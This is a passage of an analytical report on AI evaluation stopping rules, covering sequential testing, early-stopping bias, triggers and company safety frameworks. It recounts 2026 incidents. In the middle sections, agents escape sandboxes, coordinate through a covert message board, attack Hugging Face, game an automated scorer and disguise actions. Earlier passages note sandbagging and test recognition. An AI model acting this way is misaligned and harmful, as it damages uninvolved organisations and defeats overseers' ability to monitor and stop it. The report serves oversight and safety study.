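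Both methods assume a fixed schedule of looks. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this restriction by treating the 5% as a budget. The testers decide in advance how much of the budget they may have spent by the time a given share of the planned data has arrived, and each look uses up whatever has become available since the last one. They can add a look without breaking the rule, but the guarantee can weaken if they add it because the latest results look alarming.

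Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, checks the evidence after every observation. Suppose testers want to know whether a model succeeds at a task 5% or 30% of the time. They keep a ratio, starting at 1, of how well 30% explains the results compared with 5%. Each success multiplies the ratio by 6 (30/5), and each failure multiplies it by about 0.74 (70/95). To keep both kinds of error to roughly 5%, they stop and choose 30% if the ratio reaches 19, or 5% if it falls to 1/19. Two successes in a row would be enough to choose the higher rate, and ten straight failures to choose the lower. If the true rate is around 15%, however, the ratio may stay between the limits for a long time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017) suggests this as a reason why the method, which helped control the quality of wartime production,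 never became common in medicine. Reaching the lower limit means only that 5% fits the data better than 30%, and a model that succeeds one time in twenty may still be dangerous.

Newer methods remain valid whenever and for whatever reason the testers stop. Zhou and colleagues explain them through betting. A tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each attempt, bets that the model will fall short of a safety standard. The odds are set so that nobody can expect to profit if the model meets the standard. In that case, the chance that the tester's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, so a twentyfold gain is good evidence that the model falls short. The tester can choose each new question based on earlier answers, as people who probe models for weaknesses normally do. In experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Holmes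 and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start instead from an ordinary test with a fixed sample size. At each step they calculate the probability that the full test would end in a significant result if the remaining data came from chance alone, and they stop when that probability is high enough.

An oversight body doesn't have to limit the risk of a false alarm to 5%. If the harm would be irreversible and a needless pause would do little damage, it might reasonably accept a 20% risk. It should choose the figure before it sees the results, because otherwise it can always pick one that makes the latest result justify what it already wanted to do.

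### Where the assumptions fail

These methods come from settings such as clinical trials, where each patient adds new information. Ten attempts by one model at one task add less, because they share the same weights, instructions and software tools. A fault in the tools could make all ten fail. Suppose testers give a model ten tasks, ten times each, and it fails all 100 attempts. If attempts at the same task always succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made only ten observations, and the upper bound on the success rate is 26%, not 3%. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is one half, the 100 attempts are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and the bound is about 15%.

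Methods that let testers stop at any time still rely on assumptions about how scores are related. Zhou and colleagues' method assumes that scores are independent once the question is fixed, and *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* requires independent episodes or scores that satisfy a similar condition. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses Wald's test for a different problem: deciding when a model has produced enough answers to settle on one of them. The test works well in practice, but Wald's guarantee about errors no longer holds.

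The model and the test methods may also change during an evaluation. A drug company doesn't alter its pill halfway through a trial, but an AI developer trains new checkpoints, and testers improve their prompts as they learn what works. Between April and May, Mythos Preview went from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts on the 32-step attack, though chance alone could explain a difference in so small a sample. It also went from no successes to three on Cooling Tower. That sample is small too, but the three successes demonstrated a capability that earlier attempts had not. AISI concluded that its estimates of what frontier models can do can change with later versions of the same model.

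Testers can reduce these problems by using many different tasks and counting each task, rather than each attempt, as one piece of evidence. They can start a new count whenever the model or the method changes, while keeping earlier successes on record as a warning. A later version could have lost an ability, but someone would need to show that it had. Even with these steps, the stated error rates are not exact, so an oversight body should treat a result that barely crosses a boundary as weaker evidence than those rates suggest.

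### Why early alarms tend to exaggerate

Stopping a test early because of a striking result tends to exaggerate the measured effect, even under a rule that controls false alarms. Results fluctuate most when there are few of them, so such a test will often have stopped at a high point. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 medical trials that had stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. The relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early. So if the other trials showed that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, those that stopped early would typically show a cut of 43%.

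The exaggeration was greatest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Following a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the exaggeration once the researchers allowed for the number of events. For 39 of the 63 medical questions, the combined results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

*Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, a letter to the medical journal *JAMA*, accused the study of a logical error. Berry and Viele, two statisticians who design trials, object to measuring bias only in the trials that stopped, because a fair judgement of a stopping rule has to include the trials that continued under it. They have a point if the question is whether the rule is a good policy. But a single evaluation that stopped because of an alarming result has been selected for that result, so anyone interpreting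 it should expect the figure to shrink with further testing.

A simulation suggests that clinical trials stopped early for benefit often exaggerate the benefit but rarely mistake a harmful treatment for a helpful one. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with known true effects. In typical trials that stopped early, the real reduction in risk was about two thirds of the observed one, and the treatment was harmful in fewer than 1% of them. Large trials exaggerated very little. The result partly depends on assuming that nearly half of the drugs worked and only 5% did harm. If very few AI models are dangerous, a larger share of early alarms in their evaluations will be false.

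Suppose testers expect a model to comply with two of its first ten dangerous requests, but it complies with eight, so they stop testing. The model is probably worse than they expected, but its true compliance rate is probably below 80%. The testers have grounds to restrict the model, but they should base any rate they publish on new runs. Similarly, a developer that stops testing at the first reassuring result will tend to understate the danger.

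### Who sees the data in a clinical trial

Medicine also limits who may see unfinished results. A large trial often has a data monitoring committee, a small independent group that sees the accumulating results for each treatment while the doctors running the trial do not. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* says that committee members typically have experience in both clinical work and statistics, and that they are expected to consider future patients and society at large. The committee normally recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor, often the company that makes the drug, decides.

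Pocock argued for keeping interim results secret because doctors who learn that one treatment is slightly ahead may leave the trial, take patients off the other treatment too soon or interfere with the random allocation. He proposed a tiny committee, perhaps one statistician and one clinician with no part in the trial, which would show the full results to others only when the difference was large enough to justify stopping. Sponsors also have a financial conflict of interest. A sponsor that could watch the results might change the trial's length or its main measure of success to suit what it saw.

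AI developers often run the tests themselves and see every result as it arrives. They need some of this information to protect a dangerous model's weights and fix its faults. But they could let a separate group hold back some of the tests and see those results first, so that the people preparing the release could not tune the model or the schedule to them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles a monitoring committee because it makes recommendations and leaves the decision to others, but its members work for the company whose model they are judging.

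### Reasons to distrust a reassuring result

Even if the attempts were independent and honestly reported, the testers might have failed to bring out everything the model can do. Doing so is called elicitation, and it requires good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing. AISI allowed Mythos 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt at its simulated attacks. Performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expected more computing to raise it further. The score was therefore a minimum, and an attacker with more computing might do better.

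A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 tests, some models gave wrong answers on purpose after reading that a high score would lead developers to restrict them or remove an ability. The researchers had arranged those situations, so the results show that models can do this but don't measure how often they do it in ordinary evaluations. Developers and outside testers also found frontier models writing in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, which may have affected their behavior.

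Good results can be hard to interpret when a model may have recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulated test in which models were given very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That may reflect better training, as OpenAI believes, but a model that had recognized the trap would also have made no attempts.

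More attempts of the same kind do little to remove such doubts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and that with the skill it would succeed in 30% of attempts. Ten failures would lower the chance that it has the skill to about 0.3%, well below the 3.2% threshold for stopping in the earlier example of permanent harm. Now suppose that, if the model does have the skill, there is an even chance that the tests cannot bring it out. Ten failures would then lower the chance that it has the skill only to about 5.4%, and a million only to about 5.3%. Testers should instead change their methods, for instance by training the model briefly on the task, giving it better tools or watching it in real work.

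Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more formally. Passing their audit shows only that one auditor's strategy did not expose a weakness in the model. The pass certifies the whole model only if that strategy would eventually have found a weakness wherever one existed, so a pass from a weak auditor proves little.

### OpenAI's interim finding on Astra

OpenAI had to act on unfinished results in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction. OpenAI based its statement on a few days of internal evaluations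 and on expert opinion, and published no scores with it.

OpenAI applied "cannot rule out" to a model whose early performance was strong enough to make the ability a serious possibility, and it restricted its own work without waiting for proof. This use is narrower than the phrase's literal meaning, which would cover almost any capable model because no set of failures can exclude an ability completely.

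OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) stated that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused on 18 August, and that the company was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitored. The break-in at Hugging Face caused a separate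 two-week pause in training that summer.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the company suspected that the training data included material from the test. It built a new version using 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work with experts, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections when the browser opened a file, and another that took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

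The September evidence differed in kind from a high score because it included working attacks of the sort the definition describes. Waiting for it would have meant running Astra under the weaker controls for more than three weeks. But this was one case, in which the suspicion proved correct and the company judged its own model. It does not show how often the same standard would restrict a model that later turned out to be safe enough.

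## When the evaluation itself causes harm

OpenAI could gather more evidence about Astra only by running it, and running a capable model carries risks. Testers who want to measure a model's full capabilities usually switch off some of the safeguards used in the public version. If the test environment then fails to contain the model, the model may damage the systems of people uninvolved in the evaluation. Letting the test finish to gather more information is then risky, because the test itself may be causing the harm.

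The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented example. It happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI never planned to release that model, so an oversight body that examined only models approaching release would have had no reason to look at it.

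*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. The three investigators, who worked for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying the events of 7–13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response, so outsiders know about those mainly from the company's own account.

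### The warnings before the attack

The trouble began in ordinary training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied them with software. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, agents were using the same service to reach the internet without permission. Others had used strangers' exposed login details to create a page on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has no evidence this episode contributed to the July attack. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and gaining unauthorized internet access.

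An agent asking for a missing file looks harmless, so an overseer who knew only about the notes would have had little reason to stop anything. But the internet access would have justified pausing the affected training runs while somebody searched the logs. A single confirmed escape shows that the containment has failed, whatever the agent does next, just as a single confirmed success shows that a model has an ability. Searching the logs could also have revealed the activity on Hugging Face.

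A pause in May might also have kept some out-of-bounds behaviour out of the research model, although nobody could have known this at the time and nobody can say how much it would have prevented. OpenAI later found that, during a training run that contributed to the model, agents probed their surroundings outside the permitted bounds increasingly often. Some completed tasks that way and earned rewards for it, which made the behaviour more likely.

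The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, published a brief on the incident on 21 September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the brief, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who handled the next serious problem, in early July, did not know how significant the message board was, so the warning the company already had did not reach the people who needed it.

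The clearest missed opportunity came after agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the software service on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation. They could see that agents were using the service both as a message board and as a route into the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

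One argument for that advice is that the agents seemed to be inside OpenAI's own network, where the company could repair any damage. But the responders already knew that the agents had left the bounds of the test, so they only had to judge how much harm would follow. Stopping would also have caused little disruption. When OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations a week later, they resumed within about two days. If there was a 90% chance that the run was dangerous, a pause was justified under the formula for stopping as long as it prevented lasting harm worth more than a ninth of its daily cost.

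A stop on 27 June would have prevented another week of activity, during which the agents extended their control of the service. Events in early July suggest that it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The service broke down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken it over, and OpenAI shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and repaired the weakness. The rebuilt service went live early on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a different weakness, and later that day they had a new message board.

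OpenAI stopped its tests before the attack but restarted them too soon. It had repaired one technical fault without finding out why agents in separate runs were cooperating. If it had kept ExploitGym suspended until it understood this, the runs that attacked Hugging Face would not have taken place. The leaders would have needed a reason to accept a longer delay, and the observation from May could have been one.

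Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a shorter account published the same day that they "should have". "Should have" seems fair for 27 June, when the responders had the important facts, but it is harsher on the team that saw one odd agent in May.

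### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new ExploitGym experiments. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 of them used the message board by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Even if there were only 20,000 agents, someone who picked one at random to watch would have had about a 6% chance of seeing one that used the board.

OpenAI could have removed much of the pressure to cheat by limiting the time agents spent on tasks that none of its models had solved before the incident. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to find the board. Dropping all the unsolved tasks could make the test less useful, because solving one may reveal that a new model has become more capable. But some of them were impossible, and an agent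 that kept working on those could produce no useful result.

The agents first broke into an outside system on 9 July, taking over an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They attacked Hugging Face from early on Saturday 11 July until Monday. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one of the company's servers to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran their own code on 41 servers, downloaded four private collections of source code and copied some private data to public pages. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords and keys, but nobody can be certain of retrieving data that has been public.

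An overseer could have learned of the attack while it was happening, because the agents discussed it on the message board and in their written reasoning. OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the claim after studying the incident and improving its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. The monitors may do worse with behaviour nobody has seen before. A day's warning would have been enough to protect Hugging Face if somebody had stopped the runs immediately, but it might have come too late for Modal's customer.

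Overseers also need to know whether they can trust the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts to disguise actions it observed changed the logs its monitors and graders use. If so, those protected logs are more reliable than the agents' transcripts, and an outside evaluator should ask for both.

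Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without knowing where it had come from. It made the incident public on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after a separate alert on 19 July about suspicious activity in its own systems. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the following day.

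The two companies held matching evidence for several days without comparing it. Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had the stolen credentials in files its agents had stored. An oversight body that received reports from both might have made the connection sooner. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but it might have helped OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face had protected itself but could not stop the agents at their source.

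Letting the test continue also produced little of the evidence OpenAI wanted. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check this. After 8 July, a high score from these agents would have been weak evidence of the skill that ExploitGym was supposed to measure. Once agents begin to cheat on this scale, continuing the test becomes less useful and more dangerous.

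### Other tests that reached real systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. The models had reached the internet because the test environments, which an outside company provided, had been set up incorrectly.

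Occasional checks would probably have missed these cases. If each incident occupied a single transcript, someone reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only about a 3% chance of finding any of the four. Anthropic found them by searching every transcript, but by then the runs had ended. Such a search can still show which test environments leak, and how often, before anyone has to decide whether to stop the next run.

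Unsanctioned actions can be far more common in tests designed to provoke or detect them. In July, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. A rule that ended each run at its first unsanctioned action would have stopped those 10 runs without affecting the other 112. It would have prevented at most nine of the 19 actions, because each of the 10 runs would still have included one. To prevent the first action as well, testers need containment that doesn't depend on a warning.

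Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the events of September, reports that Google and Meta also confirmed containment failures. It gives no details of what their models did, so these cases suggest that the problem was widespread but are little help in judging how serious it was elsewhere. It gives more detail about an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. That happened in June, but the public learned of it only when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it on 23 September.

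Automatic shutdown can fail, though it is an obvious remedy for harm that develops faster than people can respond. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated "kill switch" did not work, and the model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The summary does not name the developer or describe any resulting damage.

Two hours is a long time in an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where agents first obtained the company's confidential data at 4.38 am on 11 July and had posted working credentials for other agents to use by 5.04. A developer that relies on automatic shutdown therefore needs to test it regularly and have a separate alarm that sounds if the model is still running a few minutes after the order to stop. It also needs someone on duty who can cut the power or the network connection without relying on the system that has just failed.

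### Incidents that nobody stopped

The 2026 test failures are few and unusual, but Perez's incident study gives a partial picture of how often anybody stops a harmful AI system of any kind. About 80% of its cases involved no stop. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents independently, using rules Perez had fixed in advance. Fixing the rules made it harder to adjust the categories to fit the results, and using two models prevented one model's peculiarities from deciding every case. The classifications could still be wrong, because two models trained on similar material can make the same mistake.

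The study classified what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible but had not happened. For informational, economic and societal harm, it was mostly legal or institutional authority. Somebody could have switched the system off, but nobody had the right or the duty to make that happen. For physical harm and for agents, what was missing was mostly a working technical way to halt the system.

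The database leaves out cases in which somebody intervened early enough to prevent any harm, so the 80% figure does not measure how often oversight fails. Suppose 100 systems begin to behave dangerously. Overseers stop 60 before they cause any harm, and nobody reports those cases. Overseers stop another eight after some harm has occurred, and the remaining 32 continue unchecked. The database would contain 40 incidents, and in 80% of them nobody stopped the system, even though overseers had stopped 68 of the original 100.

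Deciding what would have made a stop possible also involves some guesswork. Accident reports often describe the damage in detail but include little about who could have reached the controls. The difference Perez found between kinds of harm is still useful, because flaws in the database could produce it only if they affected some kinds of incident more than others. That could happen if, for instance, journalists describe the machinery in physical accidents more fully than a company's chain of command. But the finding is at least a reason not to rely on a single remedy. For example, a law that lets a regulator halt an agent achieves little if no one can find all the places where it is running.

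The responders to the June alert at OpenAI considered stopping the run, but they misjudged what the evidence meant and decided against it. The case does not fit neatly into either category, because a lack of authority or of technical means to stop the run is not the obvious explanation. Perez's wider theory allows for this, since it also covers what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. In June, the team that had seen the earlier internet access knew something that could have changed the decision.

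### Stopping a run, a test or a model

OpenAI responded in July by first ending the active runs of ExploitGym, then blocking the test from running at all, and finally shutting down the research model wherever it was in use.

| What the developer stops | When OpenAI did it | What may still continue |
|---|---|---|
| Individual runs | 19–20 July | Other runs in the same faulty environment |
| A class of tests | 20 July | The same model in training or in other tests |
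| A model and its variants | 23–29 July | Other models that can use the same weakness |

An intervention can stop a lot of activity and still miss the source of the harm. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used material left by the earlier attackers to regain administrator access, so shutting down only the research model would not have stopped them. Blocking ExploitGym would not have helped in May, when agents were escaping during ordinary training tasks. OpenAI's response on 20 July worked better because it also closed off the shared service and initially blocked all outward connections from its research sandboxes.

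The larger stops were also harder to complete. On 23 July, staff reported that everything involving the research model's family had been shut down. Six days later, they found another saved copy still in use. OpenAI has since begun building tools to let responders halt evaluations across the company by test, agent or type of work, which suggests that it had no quick way to do so in July.

A mistaken intervention does more harm when it stops more work. Ending one run by mistake wastes some computing time, but testers can usually restart it. Blocking a class of tests leaves the developer without evidence about a particular danger in any of its models. Withdrawing a model interrupts everyone who works with it, including researchers trying to make it safer. It makes sense to require more evidence and more senior approval before taking the larger steps.

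Whoever is watching a single run should decide whether to end it. The attack on Hugging Face spread over a weekend, faster than many companies could arrange a meeting of executives. A senior committee would also have to make such small decisions far too often. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. Staff on duty can stop a doubtful run first, and others can decide afterwards whether to extend the stop or restart the work.

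Other industries already let workers on site stop operations. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line may pull to halt the factory, and the similar "stop-work authority" on American offshore oil installations. In both cases, the employer may not punish a worker who sees a fault and stops work. At an AI company, this protection would matter most for a junior engineer who halts an expensive run that turns out to have been harmless.

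Even a power that everyone has may go unused. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts railway station, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, passengers went by without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Anyone could have pressed the button without permission or special knowledge, but it was not any specific person's responsibility.

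To deal with this uncertainty, OpenAI now instructs responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the staff on call in June would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. But on 11 July the agents took slightly less than 30 minutes to obtain Hugging Face's data and share its credentials, so for the fastest attacks, responders would have to pause the activity before investigating.

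## Stopping and restart conditions set in advance

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a trigger, meaning a condition set in advance that requires or permits an intervention when it occurs. At a hold point, work stops at a planned stage, whatever the results, until someone allows it to continue. If everyone is busy or undecided, work stays stopped at a hold point but continues past a trigger that nobody has noticed.

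Software can operate the simplest triggers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's systems stop the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The internet trigger needs no threshold because a model either reaches the internet or doesn't. Dangerous abilities usually grow by degrees, so triggers for them take more design.

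### A worked example

Suppose a developer is training a model and saves a checkpoint every Monday. Testers try each checkpoint on 20 different simulated network attacks, and the score takes a week to arrive. The developer believes that a model able to complete 12 of the 20 would need stronger safeguards than it now has, and that scores rise by at most two attacks a week. It might adopt this rule:

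| Part of the rule | Hypothetical answer |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | How many of the 20 attacks the checkpoint completes |
| Level | 8 |
| Who reads it | Testers outside the training team, who report to the training managers and a board committee at the same moment |
| What stops | Further training, and all use of the model except in isolated tests |
| If the score is late | Training stops on the day the score was due |
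| What releases the hold | A team that did not build the stronger safeguards has spent two weeks trying to defeat them and failed |

The trigger is 8 completed attacks rather than 12 because each score describes the model as it was a week earlier. If a checkpoint completes 7 attacks, training continues. The next checkpoint's score arrives two weeks after the developer saved the first one, and by then the model may be able to complete 11. If the trigger were 9, a checkpoint could score 8 and the model could reach 12 before the next score arrived.

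The margin disappears if a score is late and training continues. One extra week could take the model from 11 to 13, past the point where it needs the stronger safeguards. A trigger without a rule for late results therefore protects only against dangers that testers measure on time.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin of this kind because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. It also recommends pairing each measure of risk with a measure of the safeguards, so that the safeguards must have reached a set level by the time the risk reaches a given level. In the example, the hold ends when the safeguards reach the required level, and training may then continue to the next trigger.

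The developer should not be able to end the hold by retesting until the score falls below 8. If a checkpoint has a 50% chance of scoring below 8 on any one test, it has an 87.5% chance of doing so at least once in three independent tests. Testers who suspect a fault in the test should have to find and fix it, then rely on a single new score.

### Arguments for and against deciding beforehand

A rule agreed in advance saves time, which matters in an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face.

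Setting a stopping threshold in advance reduces pressure on the people who must decide whether to stop. When a warning comes just before a launch, stopping has certain and immediate consequences, such as idle staff, disappointed customers and a rival's head start, while the harm from continuing is uncertain. People who set the threshold months earlier, without knowing which launch it would interrupt, had less reason to set it too high.

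A fixed level also applies equally to a company's flagship and its minor models and, if companies share it, to competitors. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, that complains that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI wants every developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

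The main weakness of any list of triggers is that it can include only dangers its writers have thought of. A list written in April 2026 probably wouldn't have mentioned agents leaving notes for one another on a service that supplied software. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

A developer can also keep a score below the trigger without making the model safer, for example by giving it less computing power in tests, choosing unusually hard tasks or saving fewer checkpoints. A model that recognises a test may lower its own score. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a partial remedy proposed by OpenAI, which is that developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set levels of recognition that block further progress.

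The trigger level may be wrong, since someone has to choose it before knowing what the model can do. A developer needs to be able to correct it, but if the developer can raise it in the week a model reaches it, the trigger does not constrain the developer. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A reasonable compromise would be to apply a stricter level immediately, but a looser one only to models whose training has not yet begun. Overseers could also keep a general power to stop work for unforeseen reasons, but have no power to waive a trigger that a model has already reached.

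Choosing what to measure is also difficult. In its November essay, OpenAI favours using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. The essay also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Of the six parts in the worked example, OpenAI has so far proposed a quantity and the outline of a release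 condition.

### What the companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

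These scores rate the companies' written policies, and a company with a vague policy may still stop when it should. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the twelve could have improved substantially by adopting practices their competitors already use.

California's SB 53 may encourage developers to write vague stopping conditions. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. A promise to stop at 8 attacks out of 20 is much easier to break than a promise to consider stopping.

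Anthropic, which had the highest score, weakened its pause clause soon afterwards. Since 2023, it had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped that pledge and no longer promised to pause when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

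That argument has some force. In the formula for stopping, it implies that s, the share of the harm that a stop prevents, is small when a company stops alone. But it applies less well to some harms. A pause that prevents the theft of Anthropic's own weights or an attack by its own agents keeps most of its benefit even if a rival advances. The new condition also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, which the company must judge for itself and which is not directly related to how dangerous the model is.

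The new policy relies more on public goals with target dates. One goal, recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was for the company to find ways around its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic set the goal in February with a target of January 2027, and reported achieving it in October. Outsiders can track such a goal more easily than a promise to "consider" a pause, but the published goal did not commit Anthropic to stopping anything if it missed the date.

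The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a firmer clause. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI decides whether they meet that standard. It also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says publicly that it is doing so.

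Google DeepMind relies mainly on a hold point late in the process. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before externally launching a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For some levels, the company also conducts this review before large-scale internal deployment. The review can prevent a dangerous launch, but it would come too late to prevent harm during training, such as the escapes at OpenAI in May.

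### When the answer is late

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a US federal law that would require the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the centre could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that the centre could finish its evaluations on time.

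Suppose developers submit ten models a year and the centre can finish six evaluations on time. A release-if-late rule would let four models reach the public before their evaluations are finished, while a hold-if-late rule would add four models to the queue every year unless something changes. The late evaluations are also likely to be the difficult ones, because a model with unfamiliar abilities takes longer to test, so a release-if-late rule would tend to let through the models that most needed testing.

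Each rule also gives somebody a reason to be slow. If a developer can release a model when time runs out, it gains by giving testers access late or answering their questions slowly. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by starting the time limit only when the testers have everything they need. Under a hold-if-late rule, an agency could block a model indefinitely without defending a decision. The agency should at least have to explain each extension, and the developer should be able to challenge it.

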